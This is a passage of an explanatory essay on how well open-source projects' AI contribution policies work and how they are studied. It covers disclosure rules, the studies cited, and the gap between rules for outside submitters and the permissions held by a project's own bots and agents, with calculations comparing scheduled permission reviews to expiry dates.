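Effect = (change in projects with a policy) − (change in projects without one)

If disclosure rose from 10% to 30% of pull requests in the first group and from 10% to 22% in the second, the estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, or 8 percentage points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if projects write policies because slop has suddenly increased. Researchers should therefore check that the groups were following similar trends beforehand. None of the three papers that cite the study describes such a comparison, so their summaries support only an association.

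The outcomes are also hard to interpret. More comments could mean that reviewers are examining the code more closely, or that poor submissions are taking more of their time. Disclosures are hard to count because projects have different rules for them. RustPython requires a line in the commit message naming the AI tool, while the Python library Requests tells contributors to remove any label that credits an AI as co-author. If contributors followed the Requests rule, a study that counted such labels would record a fall in disclosure there.

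Zarzycki found the same disagreement in the instructions that projects write for coding agents. More repositories prohibited crediting the AI in commit messages than required it, but more required disclosing AI use in pull requests than prohibited it.

Disclosure may lead to more discussion. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found that commits that openly credited an AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments. But people may credit AI more often on large or unusual changes, which would attract questions anyway.

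Causal evidence is better for labels than for policies. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, while more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. Disclosure may therefore prompt discussion without improving the decision. But the experiment tested single revisions, and a reviewer in a real project could use the label to decide what to ask the author.

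*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller et al., 2026) used a stronger statistical method to answer a different question. It modelled how activity in 294 repositories would have continued without the changes of 2025 and compared this with what happened. Projects merged 18.18% less of the work from one-time contributors than the model predicted. Because the study treats the year 2025 as the intervention, this estimate combines the effects of everything that changed that year. If some projects introduced stricter rules in response to AI, those rules could account for part of the fall.

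Afroz and colleagues also interviewed 11 maintainers and surveyed 229 practitioners about possible responses. They warn that projects tend to choose defences that take little effort, and that these can gradually close a project to newcomers. Hora and colleagues leave open whether the countermeasures reduce slop without discouraging legitimate contributors. A project that stopped accepting outside pull requests would receive less slop, so a fair test also has to count the good contributions the project loses.

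### Rules for submitters don't limit a project's own agents

Almost all of these rules cover who may submit a change and how, whereas permission creep concerns what a program inside the project can do. Suppose a project requires outsiders to disclose AI use and take responsibility for every line, and also runs an agent that labels issues using a token with write access to code. A student who uses AI to fix a typo has to follow the policy, but the policy doesn't require anyone to ask why the labelling agent can push code.

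Hora and colleagues classified policies by their rules on six subjects: code contributions, communication, issues and security reports, disclosure, accountability, and human involvement. None of these covers the permissions of a project's own agents, partly because the study defined an AI policy as a set of rules for contributors. It would therefore have missed rules on permissions that projects keep elsewhere.

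*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) found that projects adopted these policies to protect maintainers' attention, keep people accountable, preserve meaningful review, address legal and quality concerns, and help newcomers learn. A project could achieve all of these goals and still give its own agent too much access.

Even rules that mention autonomous agents are mostly about submissions. Hora and colleagues found 26 cases in which a policy disallowed such agents. Under Bitcoin's policy, for example, autonomous agents should not open or drive pull requests. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, instructs agents to remove the project from their list of targets, which works only if they read the file and obey it.

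A few rules come closer to governing agents inside a project. DSPy, a library for building applications with language models, bans fully autonomous agents from submitting pull requests or reviews. At least two other projects have added policies on AI-generated reviews. These rules matter for an agent's authority because a review can count towards a merge. Zarzycki found that 79.3% of the repositories with instruction files for agents had at least one rule about the agent's own behaviour. But these rules are also instructions, and they don't change the agent's credentials.

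GitHub's cap on open pull requests has the same gap. It applies only to users without write access, so it doesn't restrict an agent that has write access.

### Reviewing permissions on a schedule

The most direct rule against permission creep would require someone to check each bot's permissions at fixed intervals and remove those it no longer needs. It is not known how many projects do this. The studies of AI policies looked at rules for contributors, and a project may review its bots without publishing that it does. In 2018, Homebrew asked its maintainers to check their tokens, but that was in response to an incident. GitHub recommends that administrators review their apps periodically, but that doesn't mean they do.

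A simple calculation shows how much a schedule could help. Suppose a project reviews permissions every *R* months, a need can end at any time between reviews, and each review has a chance *d* of catching a permission that is no longer needed. The average time that such a permission remains is:

Average delay = *R* × (1/*d* − 1/2)

If a review every three months catches every unneeded permission, each one lasts 1.5 months on average. The average rises to 4.5 months if each review catches only half of them, and to 13.5 months if it catches a fifth. Rushed quarterly reviews could therefore be less effective than a careful yearly review, which would bring the average to six months.

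Reviews would probably find fewer unneeded permissions with agents than with bots, because an agent that fixes failing tests may not use its write access to workflow files for three months but still need it the following week.

By contrast, a permission with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. In the earlier example, setting the labelling bot's write access to expire at the end of the one-month migration would have prevented all three months of stale access. A GitHub App's permissions have no expiry date, so a project that uses an app would need to set its own reminder.

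Expiry dates can also cause problems for bots that act rarely. If a release bot publishes once a year, its permission may expire just before the next release. Maintainers might avoid this by renewing every permission automatically, but then the expiry dates would no longer limit access.
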